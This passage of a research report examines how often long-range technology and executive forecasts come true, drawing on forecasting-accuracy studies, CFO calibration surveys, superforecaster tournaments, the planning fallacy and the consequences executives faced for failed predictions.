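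The foundation Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents, most of them by governments, United Nations bodies and research institutes. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. The analysts could establish the outcome of 435, and 152 of those (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule.

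| Group | Right | Checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | | | |
| Several methods combined | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Extending a trend in numbers | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend without numbers | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Analysis of other sources | 1 | 8 | 13% |
| **Field** | | | |
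| Population | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |
| **Time span** | | | |
| 10 years | 16 | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 94 | 260 | 36% |

The field figures add up to 147 correct forecasts, five fewer than the total.

In the table, forecasts made by extending a trend came true three times as often as those made by asking experts, but almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their success rate mostly reflects that report. Accuracy could also differ widely between documents that used the same method. NASA's *Outlook for Space* and a United Nations report on agriculture both extended numerical trends, but NASA got 19 of 28 forecasts right and the agriculture report got 2 of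 10.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't support this. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and counted a method as better if the test didn't show it was worse. After outliers were removed, expert opinion scored 17%, below the 21% for guessing.

Unlike the earlier study, the follow-up found no drop in accuracy over longer spans. The 30% rule helps long-range forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a 30-year one, but both studies used it. The difference probably comes from the samples, because almost a third of the forecasts in the follow-up were about population, which changes slowly.

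### Early and late errors

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict too late a date as too early a one, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. This seems to conflict with the record of company leaders such as Elon Musk, who expected too much too soon each time he was wrong about self-driving cars.

Part of the explanation is that an error in years can be measured only if the event happened, as it did for 236 of the 423 forecasts used in the follow-up study's statistics. Forecasts of technologies that never arrived were too optimistic, but they drop out of the comparison because they have no arrival date. Early and late errors therefore balance only among forecasts of events that happened.

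Nineteen of the events the experts predicted had happened, on average about six years earlier than expected, while about 40 had not. The experts were too cautious about the events that happened, but far too hopeful across the whole list.

### What counts as right

The 81 military forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored looked 20 to 30 years ahead and averaged 0.76, more than five times the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. Partial credit explains little of the gap, because most of the military forecasts scored exactly 0 or 1, and 59 of them (73%) scored above one half.

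The definition of success matters more. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. A technology that arrived 15 years early therefore counted as a success, though it would have failed under the 30% rule. By this standard, Tim Cook's forecast about augmented reality (AR) would be right because AR headsets are on sale, even though he predicted that a large share of people in rich countries would use AR every day. Kott and Perconti had a good reason for their rule, since armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it, but it makes their figure a poor guide to forecasts about customers.

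They also offered a looser measure, which counted a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. By that measure, 89% of the forecasts were correct. But a field can attract research money for decades without producing what anyone predicted. They concluded that such forecasts are useful for planning long-term research. Both men worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which Perconti directed.

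The 30% rule also gives odd results. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual concentration reached that level around 2005. The rule would count the forecast as a success if this had happened in any year from about 1992 to 2008, but the forecast would be five years late under the scoring rule used for executives in this report. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the follow-up study, criticized it on similar grounds because it treated every forecast as a prediction of roughly when something would first happen. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

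Many old forecasts are also too vague to score under any rule. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and another said that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy noted that the second could come true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

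Graders who know what happened can fill such gaps without noticing. The same 1964 report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The analysts found that the bazooka had existed since 1942, so they assumed they had probably misread the forecast. That was reasonable, but it shows how knowing the facts can change how a grader reads a forecast.

The analysts in the follow-up study could not establish the outcome of 326 of their 761 forecasts, so the success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all of those were wrong, to 63%, if all were right.

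### Who does the grading

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, predicted in a 1999 book what technology would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. According to *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, a futurist's blog post, he rated 115 of 147 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure his admirers have often repeated. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he divided the same book into 108 predictions and put 102 (94%) in the top two groups.

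Dan Luu, the programmer who checked Ed Zitron's predictions about AI, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Luu graded a list from Wikipedia, which was not the same set of statements Kurzweil graded. But other outside graders also gave Kurzweil much lower marks than he gave himself. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers from online forums graded 172 statements about 2009 taken from the book. They judged about 30% plainly true, about a third false and the rest in between. A later group of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019. They rated 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% false, according to Slashdot.

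Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He defended the prediction by counting a device with a multi-core processor as several computers, which few other people would do, and arguing that the total would soon pass a dozen.

A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide the text. Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel but added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers graded these as two statements, one false and one true, so half of his statements about roads counted as correct, although the only surprising one was false.

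Outside graders can also be unfair. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a volunteer who has never heard of a product may mark a correct prediction as false. Kurzweil's defenders there also argued that a forecast that comes true two or three years late deserves some credit. But the outsiders' grades are much closer to one another than to Kurzweil's own. Other forecasters have also graded themselves generously. About 15 years before 2025, *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* rated 88% of its author's own group's forecasts for that year as correct or essentially correct.

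Forecasters can grade themselves more strictly if they set the rules first. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of AI, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, each with an event, a threshold and a deadline. The following edition grades them as originally worded and gives a reason for every verdict. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. With half credit for the partly right ones, the score is 57%.

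The most recent set had the fewest fully correct predictions, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. The authors analyzed the earlier editions and found that their predictions had been most accurate about what AI companies would do and least accurate about investments and geopolitics. Many of their misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked it wrong a year later, but it came true afterwards.

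With only 69 predictions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 60%. The forecasters also chose what to predict, and they say they prefer unlikely events, which lowers their score.

| Forecasts | Number checked | Graded by | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, in Albright | 100 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Technology, up to 10 years, in Fye and colleagues | Part of 310 or more | Consultants | 38–39% |
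| Technology, 11 years or more, same study | Part of 310 or more | Consultants | 14% |
| Long-range, all fields, in Mullins | 435 | Consultants | 35% |
| Military technology, in Kott and Perconti | 81 | Ten Army scientists | 76% (average score) |
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 147 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | About 30% |
| Kurzweil on 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 12%, or 24% with "weakly true" |
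| One-year AI forecasts, in the State of AI Report | 69 | The authors | 48% |

### Missing probabilities

Nobody can check how well calibrated most of these forecasters were, because they seldom said how sure they were.

Kahn and Wiener came closest to giving a number. They wrote that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. This could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers chances from 17% to 83%. Innovations on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83%.

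If Kahn and Wiener gave each forecast a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%. But according to its preface, the book is not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. If Kahn and Wiener meant that, the list is a set of possibilities and scoring it this way is unfair.

A hit rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy notes that anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To correct for this, researchers would need to know what a simple method, such as extending the latest trend or polling educated people, would have predicted at the time, but nobody recorded that for most of these old forecasts. Few of the forecasters had much reason to care about accuracy, since the people who paid for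 the work rarely planned to check it.

Kott and Perconti mention one small study that allows a comparison with chance. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were right, a result that random guessing would equal or beat about one time in 20.

### From invention to mass market

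Most of these studies measure whether a technology came to exist. Executives usually predict that many people will buy it, which is a harder test. The closest study, Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), examines the yearly list of "breakthrough technologies" in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. After talking to experts, the editors chose ten technologies a year that they expected to "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk looked up how much money each of the 40 technologies from the 2001 and 2003 to 2005 lists was making by about 2015.

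Seven of the 40 technologies were too vague to measure. Of the other 33, four (12%) had yearly sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Eight more had sales above $1 billion, and 14 were below $100 million. The 12% figure may be too high, because Funk measured data mining by the whole market for "big data".

The magazine also missed eight technologies that took off after 2003 and had sales above $10 billion by 2015, among them smartphones, cloud computing and tablets. Funk found these by looking back at what had succeeded, so the count doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them. He blames the misses partly on the editors' focus on university science. Companies developed the smartphone and the tablet by combining parts that were already improving.

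Counting which forecasts came true usually leaves out the technologies that nobody predicted, and Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study. Reed Hastings was right about online films, but a study of Netflix's forecasts alone would not show what the company failed to foresee.

### No hit rate for executives

None of these studies covers company executives as a group. Their forecasters were mostly government planners, researchers, military writers, futurists and magazine editors. The nearest substitutes are Hudson Labs' count for Musk alone and Benjamin Todd's informal comparison of AI forecasters, whose results depend on which remarks he included.

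Executives could be more accurate than the forecasters in these studies because they have inside knowledge, or less accurate because they gain more from sounding optimistic than a United Nations agency does. The accuracy rates in these studies are therefore only a rough starting point for estimating how often executives are right.

### Estimating the chance of one forecast

Smart glasses are already on sale. Suppose the head of a company that makes them predicts in December 2026 that 100 million people will wear a pair every day by the end of 2031.

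Funk's 33 technologies are the closest comparison. If 100 million people wore $300 glasses and replaced them every three years, they would spend about $10 billion a year. Four of the 33 technologies reached that level, so the starting estimate is 12%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 5% and 27%.

The next step is to adjust for the field, the deadline and the trend. This is easiest with odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures, because multiplying odds can never push a probability above 100%. Four successes and 29 failures give odds of 0.14. The table shows a cautious and a generous version of each adjustment, with the resulting probability in brackets.

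| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Start from Funk's class | 0.14 (12%) | 0.14 (12%) |
| Field | × 1 (12%) | × 1.5 (17%) |
| Deadline | × 0.4 (5%) | × 0.7 (13%) |
| Measured trend | × 1 (5%) | × 4 (37%) |

Computing forecasts come true more often than others, but the magazine's list already consisted largely of electronics, computing and biotechnology. Glasses also have to suit people's faces and tastes, so the fact that they are a computing product should raise the estimate slightly at most.

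The deadline lowers the estimate. The magazine's technologies had 10 to 14 years to succeed, and this one has five. If success were equally likely in any year, a five-year deadline would give about 0.4 times the chance of a 12-year one. The generous figure is higher because the glasses are already in shops, while many of the magazine's technologies were still in laboratories. The finding that short-range forecasts succeed more often doesn't raise the estimate, because people predict smaller changes for next year than for the next decade. The same change is less likely to happen in less time.

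Whether a forecast extends a trend matters most. In Mullins's sample, the odds of success were 4.6 times as high for forecasts that extended a numerical trend as for expert opinion. The two groups came from different documents, so the method may explain only part of the difference, and the multiplier therefore ranges from 1 to 4. The higher figure applies only to forecasts that actually follow the trend.

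This forecast requires faster growth than the latest figures show. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, sold about 7 million pairs in 2025, for a total of about 9 million since the launch. If sales grew by 20% a year, the rate at which its wearables revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026, total sales would reach about 92 million pairs by the end of 2031. Even if every pair were still in daily use by a different person, the forecast would fail. At 50% a year, the total would be about 227 million, and the forecast would have a fair chance. It could still come true, because other companies also sell smart glasses and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

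The adjustments give a range of about 5% to 37%, and the recent slowdown puts the forecast in the lower half. The multipliers are judgments, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. But a forecast above 50% would require assumptions more favorable than those in the generous column, such as a return to the growth of 2025, when sales of Meta's glasses more than tripled.

The starting estimate should depend on the kind of forecast. If the same executive predicted only that the industry would sell more glasses in 2027 than in 2026, a better starting point would be the State of AI Report's one-year forecasts about companies and products, of which seven in ten were right. Once a speaker has a long enough record on the same subject, that record should replace the success rate for the general class of forecasts. For Musk's next date for self-driving cars, one success in 11 is a better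 starting point than four in 33.

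## How well executives judge their own uncertainty

Company leaders rarely say how sure they are, so researchers have had to ask them. The best data come from asking chief financial officers, who manage their companies' budgets and borrowing, about the stock market.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University sent a short survey to between 2,000 and 3,000 US financial officers. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analyzed the 13,346 responses that gave a full forecast for the coming year. Each forecast was for the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The officers gave the return they expected, a low figure that they thought the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

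The two outer figures form an 80% confidence interval because they leave a 10% chance on each side. If the officers had been well calibrated, the actual return would have fallen inside their ranges about 80% of the time, but it did so 36% of the time.

| One-year return on the S&P 500 | Low figure | Middle | High figure | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs' average answers | −2.7% | 5.8% | 11.8% | 14.5 points |
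| Actual returns, 1950–2011 | −13.4% | 8.4% | 28.8% | 42.2 points |

Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range as wide as history suggested. The actual return was below their low figure 30.5% of the time and above their high figure 33.2% of the time, when each should have happened 10% of the time. Their main fault was overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. If it had been optimism, most of the misses would have been in bad years.

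The 13,346 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the forecasts made in the same quarter predict the same return. Ten years contain only about ten separate yearly returns, and one of them was the crash of 2008. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this and still found that the gap between the 36% of ranges that contained the result and the intended 80% was far too large to be due to chance. Even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, only 59% of the ranges contained the result. When market uncertainty was high, the finance chiefs widened their ranges, mostly by lowering the bottom figure, but only 23% of the ranges from those quarters contained the result.

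Usually only 5% to 8% of the people polled answered, so the sample could be unusual. The researchers found no sign that overconfident officers were more likely to reply. They also checked whether the officers struggled with numbers, by asking how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% came within a year of it without a calculator. Those who did badly were no more overprecise than the others.

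### Right on average and still overconfident

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data and followed individual officers across 14,800 forecasts. Forecast and actual returns both averaged 5.0%, so the officers as a group were not biased toward high or low figures.

The officers' ranges, however, were too narrow. Boutros and colleagues converted each range into a standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average. The ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 points, while that of actual returns was 17.1.

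These figures can be used to predict how often the officers would be right, meaning that the return would fall within their range. If returns follow a bell curve, 80% of them fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. Someone who believes the standard deviation is 5.5 points will therefore give a range of 5% plus or minus about 7 points (1.28 × 5.5), or −2% to 12%. But 7 points is only 0.41 of the real standard deviation, and about 32% of results on a bell curve are that close to the average. The officers were actually right 31.5% of the time. To be right 80% of the time, they would have needed a range of 5% plus or minus about 22 points, or −17% to 27%.

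Bias and overprecision are therefore separate faults. A company that finishes half its projects two years early and half two years late has unbiased forecasts, but it is badly overprecise if it promised each date to within a month. Similarly, the forecasters in the previous section were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early, but they may not have known how far off they could be.

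The officers' lack of bias is weak evidence of forecasting skill. From 2001 to 2011, returns averaged 3.1 points below their forecasts, and the two averages matched only after the researchers added later, better years. The forecasts also didn't help to tell good years from bad ones. Answering "5%" in every survey would have done as well on average.

### What they learned from missing

Officers widen their ranges only slightly after a wrong forecast. Boutros and colleagues had 4,643 cases in which the same person forecast again after seeing the result. Those who had missed widened their ranges by about 2 points, from an average of 12.3. By the arithmetic above, that raises the chance of being right from about 28% to about 32%. At 2 points per miss, an officer would need about 14 misses to reach the 40.6-point range that matches the historical record.

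In practice they would not get there, because they learned less from each miss. They widened their ranges by about 3 points after missing on their first forecast, but not at all after missing on their ninth. The most overprecise officers, whose early ranges were less than 10 points wide, barely widened them, while those who had started with ranges of more than 20 points widened them by 7. About half of those who missed did not widen their ranges, and their next range contained the actual result only 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those who did.

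Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people revise their beliefs logically but start out too sure of them. Someone who is sure that returns hardly vary treats a crash as a fluke. The researchers don't claim that finance chiefs reason this way, and their data can't show why the first beliefs were so firm. As a group, the finance chiefs did not improve over time, and in surveys from the second half of 2011 on, their ranges contained the actual return only 24% of the time.

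Weather forecasters, by contrast, are well calibrated, and Boutros and colleagues cite research that attributes this to frequent feedback. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check hundreds of forecasts a year. A finance chief in the Duke survey had to wait a year to check one, and a founder who predicts a billion users in ten years may be able to check only one such forecast in a career.

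### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable forecasts from people who commented on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results for 284 experts and tens of thousands of forecasts. The experts typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that they were barely better than a dart-throwing chimp, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them.

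Tetlock also found that the experts journalists consulted most often were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. His explanation was that editors prefer the clear, confident stories of people who see everything through one big idea to the answers of people who keep qualifying what they say. The finding doesn't mean that appearing on television makes people worse at forecasting.

Technology reporters choose in a similar way, giving headlines to a chief executive who expects a billion users but not to one who expects between 20 million and 600 million. But Tetlock's experts were commentators, who had no company to run and seldom faced consequences for being wrong, so his result is only a reason to suspect that famous executives are more overconfident than unknown ones.

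### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments to find out whether people could forecast more accurately. Such tournaments let all forecasters compete on equal terms, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won every year. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's leader before January 2012, and could revise their estimates until each question closed.

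*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the tournament's first two years. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. People learned in training to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2%, 60 people, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

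The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are half those in the original so that, as before, someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
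| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always said 50%. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as those people did in the final week. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the table is only a rough guide, but the differences remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

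The training had a small but lasting effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that it improved scores by 6% to 11% over all four years, and that practice and intelligence each helped as well. Teams helped more, because members shared news and questioned each other's reasoning. The experiments can't isolate the effect of feedback, since everyone could see their own scores. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) found that the best behavioral sign of an accurate forecaster was how often they updated their forecasts.

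The superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as would be expected if their first-year scores had been luck. But they had also moved into teams of other excellent forecasters, so their later results reflect both their own skill and the help they got. Mellers et al. (2015) conclude in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

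The questions superforecasters answered stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. They therefore showed that people can forecast well a few months ahead, but most of the predictions that made executives famous look five or ten years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Superforecasters also earned their name by forecasting politics and economics, and they have since underestimated how fast AI would progress.

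The tournaments did require everyone to state a number. In 1961 the US military chiefs put the chance that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and Tetlock's 2019 account, the officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly understood the phrase more favorably. An investor who hears that a product "will probably" ship next year can misread the odds in the same way.

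### From the market to their own companies

A founder forecasting a product is in a very different position from a finance chief guessing at share prices. Founders know things that outsiders don't, and can add staff or cut features to meet a date. Almost nobody can predict next year's stock market. On this view, the Duke survey shows only that executives are bad at a task that isn't part of their job. Meta's forecasts of its own spending were accurate, as were some of Tesla's forecasts for its factories, which supports this view.

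Asking about the market made sense because inside knowledge helps little there and answers are easy to compare. In the second quarter of 2007, Ben-David and colleagues also asked 331 finance chiefs what return they expected on their own company's investments that year, with low and high figures in the same form as for the market. The ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 36.5 points for companies' actual returns on invested capital.

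That comparison is harsh, because lifetime returns across all of a company's projects should vary less than its results from year to year. The researchers also could not see how the projects turned out. Their better evidence is that the same people were overprecise about both the market and their own companies' projects. Officers whose range for the market was one standard deviation narrower than other officers' gave a range for their projects that was about 0.4 standard deviations narrower, and the link was slightly stronger among those with a say in investment. Boutros and colleagues also cite an estimate by Barrero (2020) that managers understate the volatility they face by about 46%, which is a large error but smaller than the one the finance chiefs made about the market.

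Companies whose finance chiefs were overprecise about long-term returns also invested more. An increase of one standard deviation in this overprecision went with investment that was higher by 0.6% of the company's assets, when the average was 8.7%. Companies whose finance chiefs were overprecise about the coming year carried slightly more debt. Investment also rose after overprecise finance chiefs arrived, which suggests that they influenced it. But companies that planned to expand may have preferred to hire confident people, and Ben-David and colleagues do not claim to know which came first.

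The survey is also informative because the finance chiefs had little reason to exaggerate. They could answer anonymously, and nobody was going to buy shares based on their answers. A founder speaking in public is prone to the same overconfidence and also has a reason to sound even more certain. Founders' inside knowledge and control should make their forecasts more accurate, but their need to get attention should make them less accurate, and the survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

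### Optimism at the top

Chief executives may be no better calibrated than their finance chiefs. In Japan, Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki (2012) asked chief executives similar questions and found that 36.3% of their 80% ranges for the stock market contained the actual result, almost the same as the American figure.

They also tend to be optimistic, which is a separate fault. Graham, Harvey and Puri gave senior executives psychological tests and found that chief executives were significantly more optimistic than the general public. Promotion may partly explain this. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers who take large risks end up either at the top or out of a job, while cautious ones end up in the middle ranks. If that is right, many top executives took large risks and were lucky.

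Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options in their own company long after a careful investor would have cashed them in. In a 2008 study, the odds that such an executive would buy another company in a given year were 65% higher than for other chief executives. The overconfident group may have had other reasons to keep their options, such as reassuring shareholders, but they were risking their own money, so at least some of their optimism was sincere.

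Founders may be even more optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed almost 3,000 new business owners. 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed. They gave similar businesses lower odds. Roughly half of new businesses in the United States close within five years, so many of these owners must have been wrong.

### The planning fallacy

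In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In the best-known experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they said 49 days on average, still a week less than the actual average.

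In 1993, Kahneman and Lovallo described a more extreme case from a team Kahneman had belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, was then asked about similar teams, and recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this when giving an estimate in line with everyone else's, but had not thought it relevant. The team went ahead anyway and finished eight years later.

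Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's first estimate the "inside view", a forecast built from the plan and its steps. A founder's launch date is another example. The "outside view" is a forecast from a base rate, such as how long similar projects usually take, and leaves out the details of the plan. They argued that executives favor the inside view because they feel in control of the outcome and see their own project as unique.

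Large public projects also run over budget. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the forecast and final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nine in ten cost more than forecast, and final costs averaged 28% above the forecasts. The errors had not shrunk in 70 years. The researchers reasoned that honest forecasters would have improved in that time, and concluded that promoters had understated costs to get projects approved. The students had no such motive and still finished late. A chief executive who is trying to sell a product may well be both misjudging the schedule and deliberately overselling it, and an outsider usually can't tell how much each contributed to a missed date.

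The outside view corrects for either cause, but it needs finished projects to compare with. It works for Elon Musk's factories. When he first promised self-driving cars, however, no company had finished such a project, and a careful forecaster would have had to choose among loose comparisons, such as earlier attempts to automate difficult jobs.

### Outside estimates from AI

Until recently, a skilled outside estimate had to come from skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting. The human scores date from 2024, and Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that these people had worked largely alone and seldom updated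 their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a tournament with fresh human forecasts, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance. In the spring of 2025 the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

Such estimates are also easy to get now. In the spring tournament on Metaculus, a program whose code anyone can copy and run came 11th of 173. The questions all resolved within a few months, so an investor can reasonably use such a program to check a company's promise for next quarter, but its record is little evidence of how well it would forecast 2035.

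## What a wrong prediction costs the person who made it

Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, David Marcus, Jack Dorsey, Brian Armstrong and Mark Fields all made predictions or promises about technology that have failed or almost certainly will. None of them is known to have lost a job as a result. Employees, shareholders and customers bore most of the harm.

### Zuckerberg and Meta's share price

Meta's shares fell nearly 62% in 2022, and the company cut 11,000 jobs that November, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *Meta's Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022*. The fall removed about $600 billion from Meta's market value. Ten years of losses at Reality Labs' 2022 rate would total $137 billion, less than a quarter of that. Meta had also reported its first fall in revenue since it went public in 2012, Apple had made it harder to target ads on iPhones, and most technology shares dropped that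 year. Zuckerberg blamed the layoffs on a different wrong forecast, that the pandemic's online boom would last, which had led him to hire too many people.

Meta's shares rose 136.8% between January and late October 2023, and Zuckerberg's fortune grew by $59 billion (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's $46.5 billion loss on the metaverse*). That gain exceeded Reality Labs' total losses since 2019. Shareholders who had held since the start of 2022 were still down about 10%, because the shares had fallen 62% that year and needed to rise 163% to recover.

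Reality Labs lost more money in 2023 than in 2022, so success in the metaverse can't explain the recovery. Meta's operating profit rose 62% that year because of advertising and lower costs, according to Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. But investors did care about the metaverse spending. Meta's shares rose 4% in 2025 on news that it planned to cut that spending, according to Aftermath's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Never Right*. That added about $60 billion to the company's value, or roughly three years of the division's losses.

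Shareholders could not have forced that cut earlier, because Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, giving him about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the stock. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion the next year.

### Musk, Tesla's value and his pay

Musk missed deadlines for robotaxis, robots and AI models in 2025, while investors pushed up the valuations of Tesla and his other companies, according to The Information. In October 2026, *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) still put Tesla's value at around a trillion dollars.

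Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk doesn't control a majority of the votes, so Tesla's shareholders could have refused to reward him. They approved a pay package in 2018, and after a Delaware judge canceled it in January 2024, they voted for it again that June. In November 2025 they approved a new package worth up to about $1 trillion in shares, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favor. A month later Delaware's Supreme Court restored the 2018 package, ruling that canceling it had been the wrong remedy, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). The case concerned how Tesla's directors had agreed to the pay, not missed forecasts.

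Both packages pay Musk partly for raising Tesla's market value, which goes up when investors believe his forecasts, whether or not they later come true. But some customers paid as much as $15,000 for Tesla's FSD software, and owners of older cars have since learned that the cars' computers can't drive unsupervised.

### Marcus, Dorsey, Armstrong and Fields

Marcus left Meta at the end of 2021, before the Libra project's sale. Within months he co-founded Lightspark, a payments company backed by prominent crypto investors. Many of Libra's employees moved to other blockchain projects, according to Coinlive, and two groups founded startups that each raised at least $300 million in 2022. Silvergate, the bank that bought the technology, wrote off its investment a year later, so its shareholders bore much of the cost of the failure.

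Dorsey stepped down as head of Twitter in November 2021. An activist investor had tried to remove him the year before, mainly because he was running two companies at once. His bitcoin forecast has not cost his other company, now called Block, any money so far. Block bought about 8,000 bitcoin for $220 million in 2020 and 2021. Those coins would be worth about $650 million at the fall 2026 price.

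Armstrong still runs Coinbase. In June 2022, a month after he forecast a billion crypto users within a decade, Coinbase laid off 18% of its staff, and in January 2023 it laid off another 20%. Armstrong admitted it had hired too many people. The immediate cause of the layoffs was a crash in crypto prices, but a company that expects a billion users is also more likely to overhire.

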